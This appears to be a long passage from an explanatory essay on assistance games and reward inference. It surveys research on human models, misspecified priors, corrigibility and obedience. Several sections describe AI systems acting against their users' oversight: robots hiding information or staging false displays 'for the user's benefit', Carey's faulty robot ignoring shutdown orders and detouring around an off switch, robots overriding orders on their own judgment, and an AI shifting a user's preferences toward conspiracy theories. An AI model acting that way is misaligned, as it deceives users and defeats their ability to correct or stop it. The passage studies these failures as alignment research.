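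Both results require the user to play her part of the optimal strategy, and she may not be able to. When the noisy user reads that only 1 is at stake, she can't choose as carefully as she would if it were 4. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who draws no conclusions from the robot's decision to ask her. In one example, giving this user a more detailed observation lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so the robot would have a reason to keep the detail from her.

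If the user responds optimally, the robot never needs to hide anything unless it has private information and can't send her free messages that she understands. In the example with the two machines, messages from the robot don't help, because it is the user who needs to communicate her preference. If messages can go both ways, she can say which type she prefers, pick her favourite brand, and get 11. These results don't cover the noisy user, and messages wouldn't obviously help her, since neither player in that example has private information. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter for assistants that can send text, because reading takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

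### A code the user never learned

The two-machine example also has an optimal policy pair that needs neither messages nor a false display. The user picks machine 1 to mean "I prefer GPUs" and machine 2 to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever their brands. This also earns 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues call it implausible because the players would need to agree on the code beforehand and the user would need to ignore her preference between the machines in front of her.

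Another game from Garber and colleagues shows what happens without an agreement. Each player privately sees a 1 or a 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot's action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one optimal pair of strategies, the robot acts at once if it sees a 1 and waits for the user's decision if it sees a 2. The user allows the action if she sees a 1 and stops it if she sees a 2. This pair earns 0.75 on average. Swapping 1 and 2 throughout gives another optimal pair.

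If the robot follows one of these plans and the user follows the other, they earn 0 on average, while a robot that always acted without asking would earn 0.5. As in the lava example, a robot and a user who follow different optimal plans can do worse together than a robot that ignores the user. If the robot thinks the user is equally likely to be following either plan, its best policy is never to wait.

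None of this counts against the best response to the actual user, because a robot that plays it has to fit the plan she really follows. A robot might also learn her code over time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed algorithms for repeated games in which the user rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly to it. That division of work seems right, since few people would put up with an assistant that kept changing what their actions meant. But in these games the user also learns by an algorithm.

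### Whether the intuition is wrong

These behaviours may really serve the user, in which case our discomfort is misplaced. Emmons and colleagues lean towards this view. All the interference they study is for the user's benefit, and they suggest that not all of it is inherently bad. The shortened list is easy to accept, since people routinely filter out things they can't use.

If some of the other cases still seem wrong, the payoffs may have left out something the user cares about. Suppose she minds being bypassed, and each instance lowers her payoff by *c*. In the file game, running legacy code without asking is then worth 1 − *c*. Once *c* is above 1, the optimal robot switches itself off when it has legacy code and waits when it has modern code, so it never bypasses her. This earns 1.25 on average, which is still more than the 1 it would earn by always waiting. The reward could account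 for a dislike of false displays in the same way. Garber and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the payoff in a formal model may not capture everything a person prefers, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a cause for concern.

The alternative is to require honesty and openness to correction in the definition itself, whatever the reward is. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs such an assistant, with five separate scores in strict order of priority: waiting for the user, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that this assistant always waits in a version of Garber and colleagues' game with messages, regardless of what each player can see or how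 unreliable the user is.

In the file game, this rule lowers the average payoff by 0.75 if the assistant can't say which code it has, and doesn't lower it if the assistant can. But the rule applies to humans "however unreliable", including the toddler in the self-driving car, who would get the final say unless the designers removed the option of waiting. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a corrigible assistant can do harm on average and one that resists correction can do good.

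The honesty requirement covers only the messages the assistant sends. A shortened list contains no false statement, so it would pass unless someone counted it as a claim to be complete. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference happens and letting them override it. The shortened CUDA list would still be useful under that rule, but the false GPU machine would not, because the trick works only if the user thinks the machine might be real.

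The defenders of optimal play seem to be right about outcomes. If the reward includes everything the user cares about, and the robot's prior and human model are correct, then no policy serves its users better on average than the best response to them. A rule that forbids part of that policy cannot raise their average reward and may lower it.

Optimal play isn't enough to give a user good reason to trust an assistant. She can't tell a false display meant to help her from one meant to exploit her, because in both cases the robot has hidden what she would need to check. She also can't confirm that its prior and its model of her are correct. Nayebi motivates the fixed priorities with a result about agents whose reward wrongly counts some catastrophes as good, and a rule about waiting is worth having when that kind of error is present. Like insurance, the rule gives up some benefit in exchange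 for protection, and it gives up least when the assistant can explain what it has seen.

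## The robot's model of how the user behaves

A robot that sees a user make two staples can't conclude that she wants staples unless it assumes something about how people act on what they want. That assumption is its human model, ĥ, which gives the probability of each action for each possible θ. After the user takes action *a* in state *s*, the robot revises its prior by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid s, a) = \frac{\hat P(\theta)\,\hat h(a \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \hat P(\theta')\,\hat h(a \mid s, \theta')}$$

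Everything the robot learns about the user's values from behaviour depends on ĥ. If the probability ĥ assigns to two staples were the same for every θ, that factor would cancel in Bayes' rule, and the robot would keep its prior no matter how many staples it saw.

### One habit, five human models

The simplest human model is the *perfect expert*, who always takes the action worth most to her. More common in practice is the noisily rational user from the off-switch game, whose formula extends to any number of actions:

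$$\hat h(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(s,a')/\beta}}$$

*Q* is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and β is again the amount of noise. A third model is the *deliberate teacher*, who chooses what to do for its effect on the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, start from a "literal" robot, which assumes that nobody is teaching it. Their teacher favours demonstrations that make this robot believe the truth:

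$$\hat h_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid d)$$

Suppose a user in the paperclip game has θ = 0.9, so she values a paperclip nine times as much as a staple. She makes two staples out of habit, because she made them for years in her last job. A robot that assumes expert demonstration infers that θ is below one half, with a mean of 0.25. It makes 90 staples and expects them to be worth 67.5. They are worth 9 to her, and 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

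Other human models lead to other results from the same two staples and the same uniform prior:

| Human model | Mean θ after two staples | The robot makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 0.25 | 90 staples | 9 |
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 0.35 | 90 staples | 9 |
| Noisily rational, β = 4 | 0.46 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Teacher from the team optimum | 0.22 | 90 staples | 9 |
| Perverse (makes what she likes least) | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 81 |

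Allowing for a little noise doesn't help her. With β = 1, the robot expects someone with her tastes to make two staples 12% of the time, but it still favours staples. Once β is above about 3, the robot makes 50 of each, which is much better for her. But it then makes 50 of each whatever it sees, so people who make their favourite item get 51.5 on average instead of 69.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their grid simulation, where they varied how close to optimal the robot expected its demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, but if it expects perfect behaviour, the demonstrator can't show which of the many reward functions with the same best path is hers. They ran this test only with the teaching demonstrator, so the best setting for ordinary users might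 be different.

Whether the robot that assumes an expert has made a modelling error, or this user is just unlucky, depends on how many people share her habit. If one user in ten makes two staples regardless of her tastes and the rest make their favourite, the correct mean after two staples is about 0.30, and 90 staples is still the best response. The robot's choice is then reasonable given what it knew but wrong for this user, like the assistant's choice to buy apples. Staples stop being the best response only when more than about 64% of users have the habit. If all of them have it, two staples carry no information about their tastes, and the robot still expects to earn 69 but earns 46 on average, when it could have earned 51.

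### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

The explanation in the last row of the table is hard to rule out, even though it seems absurd. "She values staples and acts well" and "she values paperclips and acts perversely" both predict two staples. If the robot starts out believing the first explanation is 99 times as likely as the second, a thousand observations won't change that ratio, because both explanations predict each one equally well.

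Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour. They assume the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

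A robot that assumes nothing about the planner can be badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if any reward function might be the true one, then whatever such a robot does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. In the paperclip game, where only θ is unknown, a robot that makes 50 of each never has a regret above 40, out of a possible 90. So narrowing the range of reward functions helps a little, but somebody has to justify it.

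Scientists meet a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The more surprising part of the paper is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They then construct three silly explanations of a person:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
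- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does in each situation, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each silly explanation needs a description of the user's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The true pair of planner and reward function can't be much simpler, because running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour. So a preference for simplicity never favours the true pair much over the silly explanations. It also fails to rule out the perverse explanation, since putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation.

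### How well the result holds up

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair needs a huge program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations like negation are short. Small differences in length could still matter in a reasonable language, because a simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so ten bits amount to odds of about a thousand to one. But there is no reason to expect those ten bits to favour the true pair, since a program that picks the largest number is about as long as one that picks the smallest.

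Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the silly ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the silly pairs. Their evidence is that judgements about human bias are full of arbitrary detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and seem to sway it more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about what explains an action, and they change their minds about which of their own choices were rational. All of this is plausible, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would still fail to pick out the reasonable pair if that pair were as simple as the silly ones.

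The most disputable premise is that the robot has only behaviour and simplicity to go on. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation. One example would be that someone who repeatedly forgets her password doesn't enjoy resetting it. Designers could try to give a robot the same assumptions, since the theorem only rules out learning them from behaviour.

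If an aligned assistant is defined as one that plays the best response to the actual user, its policy depends on how users really behave, *h*, and what they really value, *D*. Many combinations of *h* and *D*, including the perverse one, produce exactly the same observable behaviour, and each has a different best response. Checking an assistant against this definition therefore requires normative assumptions, however much data there is. The definition still specifies a policy, provided there is a fact about what users value. Defining alignment as the optimum under the robot's own beliefs avoids the difficulty only by accepting whatever the robot assumes.

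### Unlimited data and better prediction

Christiano made much the same point without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

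Although a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what she would have done. To do better than she would, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour were mistakes, so Christiano called the model of her errors "the main affair". He doubted it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Research in cognitive science might help, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

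Real robots have much less than a complete table, and ordinary misunderstandings can lead them to wrong conclusions. Steinhardt and Evans's *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A robot that assumes people know all the relevant facts will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the mind. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, the blow may not be evidence of what he values.

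Steinhardt and Evans use the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work is equally unpleasant on any day, and finishing earlier is slightly better, so a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Alice does it on the last day. They compared a model that assumes she is noisily rational with one that allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, a common human bias. After six days of watching her put the task off, the first model implies with great confidence that she doesn't care about it, which the second model never does. When she finishes, the whole episode is explained as noise under the first model, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started.

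A robot that acted on the first model might helpfully cancel the task on day seven. Alice would be furious, and rightly so.

A robot can predict a user's behavior well and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A robot that thinks she enjoys the work will predict her behavior correctly on 99 of those days. A robot that understands her goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it might predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how she works may reveal the goal, since people who work towards an exam study differently from people who study for fun. They doubt that these details will always be enough, because models that ignore the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that include it.

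Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people better can be worse for inferring what they want. Their example, adapted here to office supplies, has nine users, three who want paperclips and six who want staples. Two of the paperclip users take action A and one takes B. Two of the staple users take B and four take C. An accurate human model matches these frequencies, while an inaccurate one has the staple users choosing B twice as often as C. Under both models, A identifies a paperclip user and C a staple user. If the robot starts with even odds, it still has even odds after seeing B under the accurate model. Under the inaccurate one it favours staples by two to one, which is the true ratio among users who take B. The inaccurate model gives the better inference only because the prior was also wrong and the two errors cancel. Designers who tune a human model against a faulty prior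 could easily end up in this position.

### How much a small error costs

No model of the user will be exactly right, so assistance games are of little practical use if small errors in the model, ĥ, ruin the robot's inference about what the user wants. Theoretical results on whether they do are mixed, and some are alarming.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a robot can make about a person and still, with unlimited data, learn a reward function with the right optimal policies. The expert model tolerates no error, but the noisily rational model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A 2025 summary of the paper gives the example of someone who usually picks the best option and otherwise picks at random. The habitual staple-maker doesn't qualify, because the action she takes most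 often isn't her best one. If the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, the only error it can make is a wrong value of β.

None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or what she thinks her actions will lead to. This might have meant little in the 2022 paper, which counted any deviation from the right optimal policies as failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured how far the learned reward could be from the true one. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They proved that any error about the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

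Suppose a user loses 980 points when she enters a certain room and gains 1,000 points one step later. If her discount factor is 0.98, the two cancel, and her choice depends on some other reason worth a point or so. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 calculates a net gain of 10 points, so it expects anyone with her reward function to enter the room every time. When she doesn't, it rules out her true reward function and settles on another that fits her behavior.

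The main reason to be less alarmed is that few people have preferences like that. The theorem is about guarantees that cover every possible reward function, including very strange ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some reward functions could remove the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

Another of their results covers any human model in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, as in the noisily rational model. If the person's real behaviour differs even slightly from such a model, the learned reward may be almost as wrong as possible. This is less serious than it sounds, because their measure of error ignores how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Noisily rational users with θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.51 behave almost identically, but they rank 90 staples and 90 paperclips in opposite orders. If those are the only options,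 a robot that confuses the two users is completely wrong by that measure, yet the user loses 1.8 points out of about 46.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. But their result relies on an invented person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, which seems unlikely to occur by accident.

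Hong and colleagues then proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model, provided that behaviour responds regularly enough to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla. They also found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though the condition seems intuitive.

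When the error is in the discount factor, their bound can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 500 between the two policies, when 5 is already large. So the two groups don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data and that behaviour is regular, while Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions and allow for cases where they fail.

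Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In small grid worlds, their simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over their movements. In the video game Lunar Lander, they trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They then moved the robot's model of the human step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model did, with no sign of a small modelling error ruining the inference. But the robot only had to learn a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and people's values presumably have many more dimensions on which an inference can go wrong.

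A robot can also start with a model of the human that is far from accurate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that had a correct model of a simulated person's bias with robots that assumed everyone was noisily rational. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see as far as a bigger one. The robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. Some biases even made the person's preferences easier to infer, as long as the robot's model included them.

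### Literal and teaching users

Designers also have to decide whether the robot should expect the user to teach it. In the paperclip game, the user teaches the robot when the two play optimally as a team, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advised designers to expect people to teach. Even so, the robot should not necessarily interpret everything the user does as a lesson.

Milli and Dragan show the risk of wrongly expecting the user to teach, using a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal user is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden if it expects a literal user, and certain if it expects a teacher. That certainty is unjustified if the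 person was just walking home.

They proved that one of the two possible mismatches is never worse than the other. Write $H_{\text{lit}}$ and $H_{\text{teach}}$ for the literal and the teaching user, $R_{\text{lit}}$ and $R_{\text{teach}}$ for the robot's best response to each, and *U* for the shared payoff. In any game with a shared payoff,

$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{teach}}) \ge U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{teach}})$$

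The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of user. The middle step holds because the teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the teacher does at least as well with it as the literal user does. Taking a teacher literally is therefore at least as good as mistaking a literal user for a teacher. In the paperclip game the choice makes no difference, since both robots respond identically to every action.

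Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on recorded behaviour from sixty people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a penalty, and the robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was correct. Some of the people knew that a learner would study their route. The literal robot was clearly more accurate than the teaching robot with people who were not teaching, as the theorem predicts. It was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, although the theorem implies that the teaching robot should do at least as well with them. This second difference was not statistically significant.

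Part of the gap arises because the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot. The rest of the gap must come from ways of teaching that nobody had modelled. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easy to teach, instead of robots that read more into what people do. That seems sensible, at least until someone has a much better model of how people teach.

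### Speech, obvious facts and unusual futures

A robot can learn about people's preferences from what they say and write, including their complaints and answers to questions, as well as from what they do. For example, someone can say that slavery is terrible even if nothing she does in her daily life would reveal that view. With enough different kinds of evidence, an error in how the robot interprets one kind should show up as a conflict with the others.

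Combining sources of evidence helps a lot when their errors are independent. Five independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, and that all agree, give odds of 59,049 to 1. Combining them doesn't help with an error that affects every source in the same way. If the robot puts a 5% probability on people being perverse in everything, including what they say, no amount of agreement can raise its confidence above 95%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers speech as well, because speech is a kind of behaviour.

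A designer can build in the assumption that people do not always act against their own preferences. This assumption is normative but hardly controversial, and it settles a lot about what people want. People look both ways before crossing the road, lock their doors, go to the doctor and say that they would rather not be killed. Only a very strange human model would lead the robot to miss that they want to stay safe and alive. The worry that a slightly wrong ĥ will lead a robot to murder its users therefore seems exaggerated, at least if the robot is trying to maximise their reward and has ordinary evidence about people.

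Finer questions are harder because reasonable models give different answers to them. Someone who spends two hours every night scrolling through videos may enjoy it or may be giving in to a temptation she regrets. If the robot is only planning her Thursday evening, a wrong guess does little harm, and she can complain. Christiano thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

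The difficulty is greatest for futures unlike anything people have experienced. People today never choose directly between, say, a world of contented people with very little freedom and a world of free people who are often unhappy, so a robot has to extrapolate from small choices and from what people say about situations they have never been in. Two models of human behavior can make the same predictions about almost every ordinary day, even though in one, nightly scrolling through videos is something people value, and in the other it is a weakness. The difference would matter if a robot designed a whole society, because the first model would lead it to fill that society with videos.

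## The prior over rewards, and whether there is a fixed reward

Even a robot with a perfect human model needs a prior over rewards, and some errors in that prior are much worse than others. The mildest is to give the true θ too little weight. Suppose a robot starts at odds of 99 to 1 against the true θ, and each user action it observes is three times as likely if that θ is correct as if it isn't. Five observations multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, so the robot favours the true θ by about 2.5 to 1. Ten observations bring the odds to almost 600 to 1. Even a robot that initially gave the true θ one chance in a million would need only thirteen observations to consider it more likely than not.

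This only works if the robot keeps getting observations. A confident robot may stop asking questions, as Rob did with the second hotel, and then it never collects the evidence that would have corrected it. Wrong weights also do their harm early, so they matter most when the robot's first decisions are irreversible.

### When the truth is missing

Bayes' rule only rescales the probabilities a robot starts with, so if the robot initially assigns zero probability to the true θ, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

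Suppose the robot in the paperclip game has a prior that is uniform between 0.5 and 1, perhaps because its designers had only met people who prefer paperclips. Its user has θ = 0.1 and makes two staples. No θ in the robot's range would give her a reason to prefer that, so the robot treats it as a slip. If it thinks the slip is equally likely under every θ, the observation cancels out of Bayes' rule and the mean of its belief stays at 0.75, even if she makes a hundred more pairs of staples. The robot makes 90 paperclips and expects them to be worth 67.5. They are worth 9 to her, and 90 staples would have been worth 81.

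A robot that expects noisily rational users does a little better, because choosing staples by mistake is more likely when θ is close to 0.5. As she keeps making staples, its belief concentrates on 0.5, the closest value to the truth that it considers possible. It then makes 50 of each item, which are worth 50 to her. But it also becomes more certain with every pair that she values the two items equally, so it has less and less reason to ask.

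### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games around a fault of this kind. The user orders one of two actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function, with θ left to be learned, but in the tenth a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, and the faulty robot scores it as 2 + 52θ:

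| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action at both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever the user orders, and learning θ doesn't change what it does. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the user loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her average payoff is −1.05, so she would do better without a robot.

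Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot has started on the risky action but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order to shut down and the loss remains. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

A hard-coded override, which shuts the robot down on command whatever it has calculated, does help. The user can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. Working robots earn her 1 and faulty ones 0, so she averages 0.9. (She can reach 1.45 if she also orders the risky action whenever θ is 0.)

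The override fails if the robot can reach the risky action by a path that avoids the switch. The faulty robot believes it is doing excellent work, so it thinks the user would shut it down only by mistake. It also knows that people sometimes make mistakes, so it takes the detour, and the loss of 50 occurs again.

Carey tried two repairs. One gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but robots that work correctly then shut themselves down too, and the game produces no value. The other gives the robot, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can reuse the parts of the switch. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior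 and reward function being free of mistakes.

The numbers in these games are invented, and a one-in-ten rate of sign errors is high, but the mechanism works whatever the error rate, as long as the robot gives no probability to its own fault. Suppose instead that every robot allowed a 10% chance that its reward function had the wrong sign, and knew that users pick an action at random one time in a hundred. A faulty robot that received an order for the safe action would then be about 92% sure that its sign was wrong, because by its own scoring nobody has a reason to give that order. It would obey, and the game would be worth 1.5. A little doubt is therefore enough if it covers the actual fault, but the designers have to anticipate that fault. Carey mentions mistaken priors and mistaken discount rates as other errors that could cause the same problem.

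Like the robot with absurd beliefs, the faulty robot plays optimally given its own beliefs, but its policy is far from the best response to its user.

### Obedience with too few features and too many

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how much a robot gains by using its own judgment instead of always obeying, and how that gain changes when its model of the reward is wrong. In their setup, the user gives an order in every round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with weights θ.

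"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot which acts on the mean of its belief about θ earns, on average, at least as much in every round as a robot that always obeys. This is because a robot with correct beliefs picks the best available policy, and always obeying is one of those policies. The paper also proves that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the user is perfectly rational. With any other user, always obeying gives up some reward. The robot learns more slowly about more irrational users, but its gain from autonomy is eventually larger with them.

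All of this assumes that the robot has the right features. Milli and colleagues simulated noisily rational users who cared about ten features, and gave some robots too many features and others too few. Robots with too many still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually gained as much as possible. They also obeyed more often than robots with exactly the right features. Robots with too few obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed.

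For example, suppose three chairs cost 20, 40 and 60 pounds, and a user orders a shopping robot to buy the 40-pound one because it is the most comfortable. The robot tracks only price. It buys the cheapest chair if it thinks she likes to save money, and the most expensive if it thinks she likes expensive things. No weight on price makes the middle chair the best, so the robot will never buy what she asked for. A robot that also tracks comfort can make sense of the order. One that tracks colour as well could also explain the order by colour, and will tend to follow her orders until it learns that she doesn't care about colour. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

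They also found a way for a robot to detect that features are missing. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if it had seen no others. They proved that, given a generous limit on the size of the weights, a robot that acts on whichever θ makes the orders so far most probable follows its first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. If such a robot would have refused many of the ten, its range of θ is probably wrong, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations this check raised the reward when features were missing and did not lower it in the long run when none were.

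The robot whose prior rules out a preference for staples would fail the check immediately, and so would Carey's faulty robot as soon as someone ordered the safe action. But the check misses some faults, such as when a robot has a single label for two different actions, one good and one bad. In Carey's example, the user always takes the good action, so the robot predicts her perfectly and passes the check. It then performs the bad action every time, which means that if the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

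The check was designed for the simple robot, and Milli and colleagues knew of no equivalent for the optimal one. Another advantage of the simple robot is that misjudging how noisy the user's orders are doesn't change its actions, though it may change the optimal robot's. So when the model is wrong, a robot that doesn't play optimally by its own beliefs can serve its user better than one that does.

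### A prior over every computable reward

Some defenders of assistance games try to avoid leaving out the true reward function by using a universal prior, which extends the simplicity prior from the previous section to every reward function that a computer program can calculate. Each extra bit still halves a program's weight, but no program starts with zero. As long as a program can compute what the user values, the prior may give the truth too little weight but doesn't exclude it, so evidence can correct the error. If the true program is 1,000 bits longer than a rival, the starting odds against it are 2^1000 to 1, yet 631 observations that each favour it by 3 to 1 would be enough to overturn them.

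One objection to a universal prior is that it can't be computed exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever finish. A real robot would have to use an approximation, which would leave things out. Carey adds that the approximation would have to be free of bugs and keep track of everything that could matter in any future situation. A universal prior also doesn't protect against a sign error in the code that uses it.

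The other objection is just as serious. To learn from two staples, the robot also needs a human model that relates behaviour to rewards, and a prior over reward functions doesn't include one. It is also unclear what the programs take as input. A reward for what the robot's camera shows is different from a reward for what happens in the world, and the second requires some way of describing the world. If the designers extend the prior to cover human models too, they face the problem from the previous section, where perverse explanations predict behaviour exactly as well as sensible ones.

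### Users who are still finding out

So far the user has had a fixed θ and has known it, but many people don't know what they like until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models this with a standard problem about a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates. In each round the user asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the user sees what it pays. The payout rates are the θ of this game, and they are fixed, but neither player knows them at the start.

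If the user did know the rates and only occasionally asked for the wrong machine, the robot could play whichever machine she had asked for most often, and would make only a limited number of mistakes however long the game lasted. The same policy can fail badly with a user who is still learning the rates. Suppose a user would like coffee better than tea, but her first cup of coffee is bad, so she asks for tea from then on. The robot assumes she knows her own taste and always brings tea, and neither of them finds out that she would prefer coffee. A better robot sometimes brings coffee. Chan and colleagues proved that if the user most often asks for whatever has been best on average so far, some robot policy makes the share of bad choices shrink towards zero.

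They then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four machines. Robots that assumed the user already knew the rates lowered the total reward for four of the five, by as much as 4 points, compared with leaving the user alone. Robots with the right model of the learner raised it for four of the five, and the exception was a learner so good that it had almost nothing to gain. The learners that did best alone were not the best partners for a robot. One crude learner repeats any choice that paid and switches at random after any that didn't. It does poorly alone, but the robot can work out from its requests exactly what each round paid, so the pair can do as well as an ideal learner who sees the payments directly. These users were all simple algorithms, and real people presumably learn in messier ways.

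The assistance game can cover this case with little change. The hidden part of the state now includes what the user has learned so far as well as θ, and the robot plans as before. The best response to the actual user is still well defined, because there is still a fact about what she would like best.

### Preferences the assistant can change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from changes of value. Someone who discovers that she likes coffee is better informed than before, but someone who drifts into new values, or sets out to acquire them, need not be. "What she would want if she knew more" then no longer defines a target for the assistant. An assistant may find it hard to tell the two apart, since a person who discovers a love of opera and one who develops it may both ask for opera tickets.

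The difficulty grows when the assistant causes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change from step to step, partly in response to what the AI does. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores each step without conspiracy theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. If the AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100.

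A natural way to extend the assistance game is to make θ part of the changing state and score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

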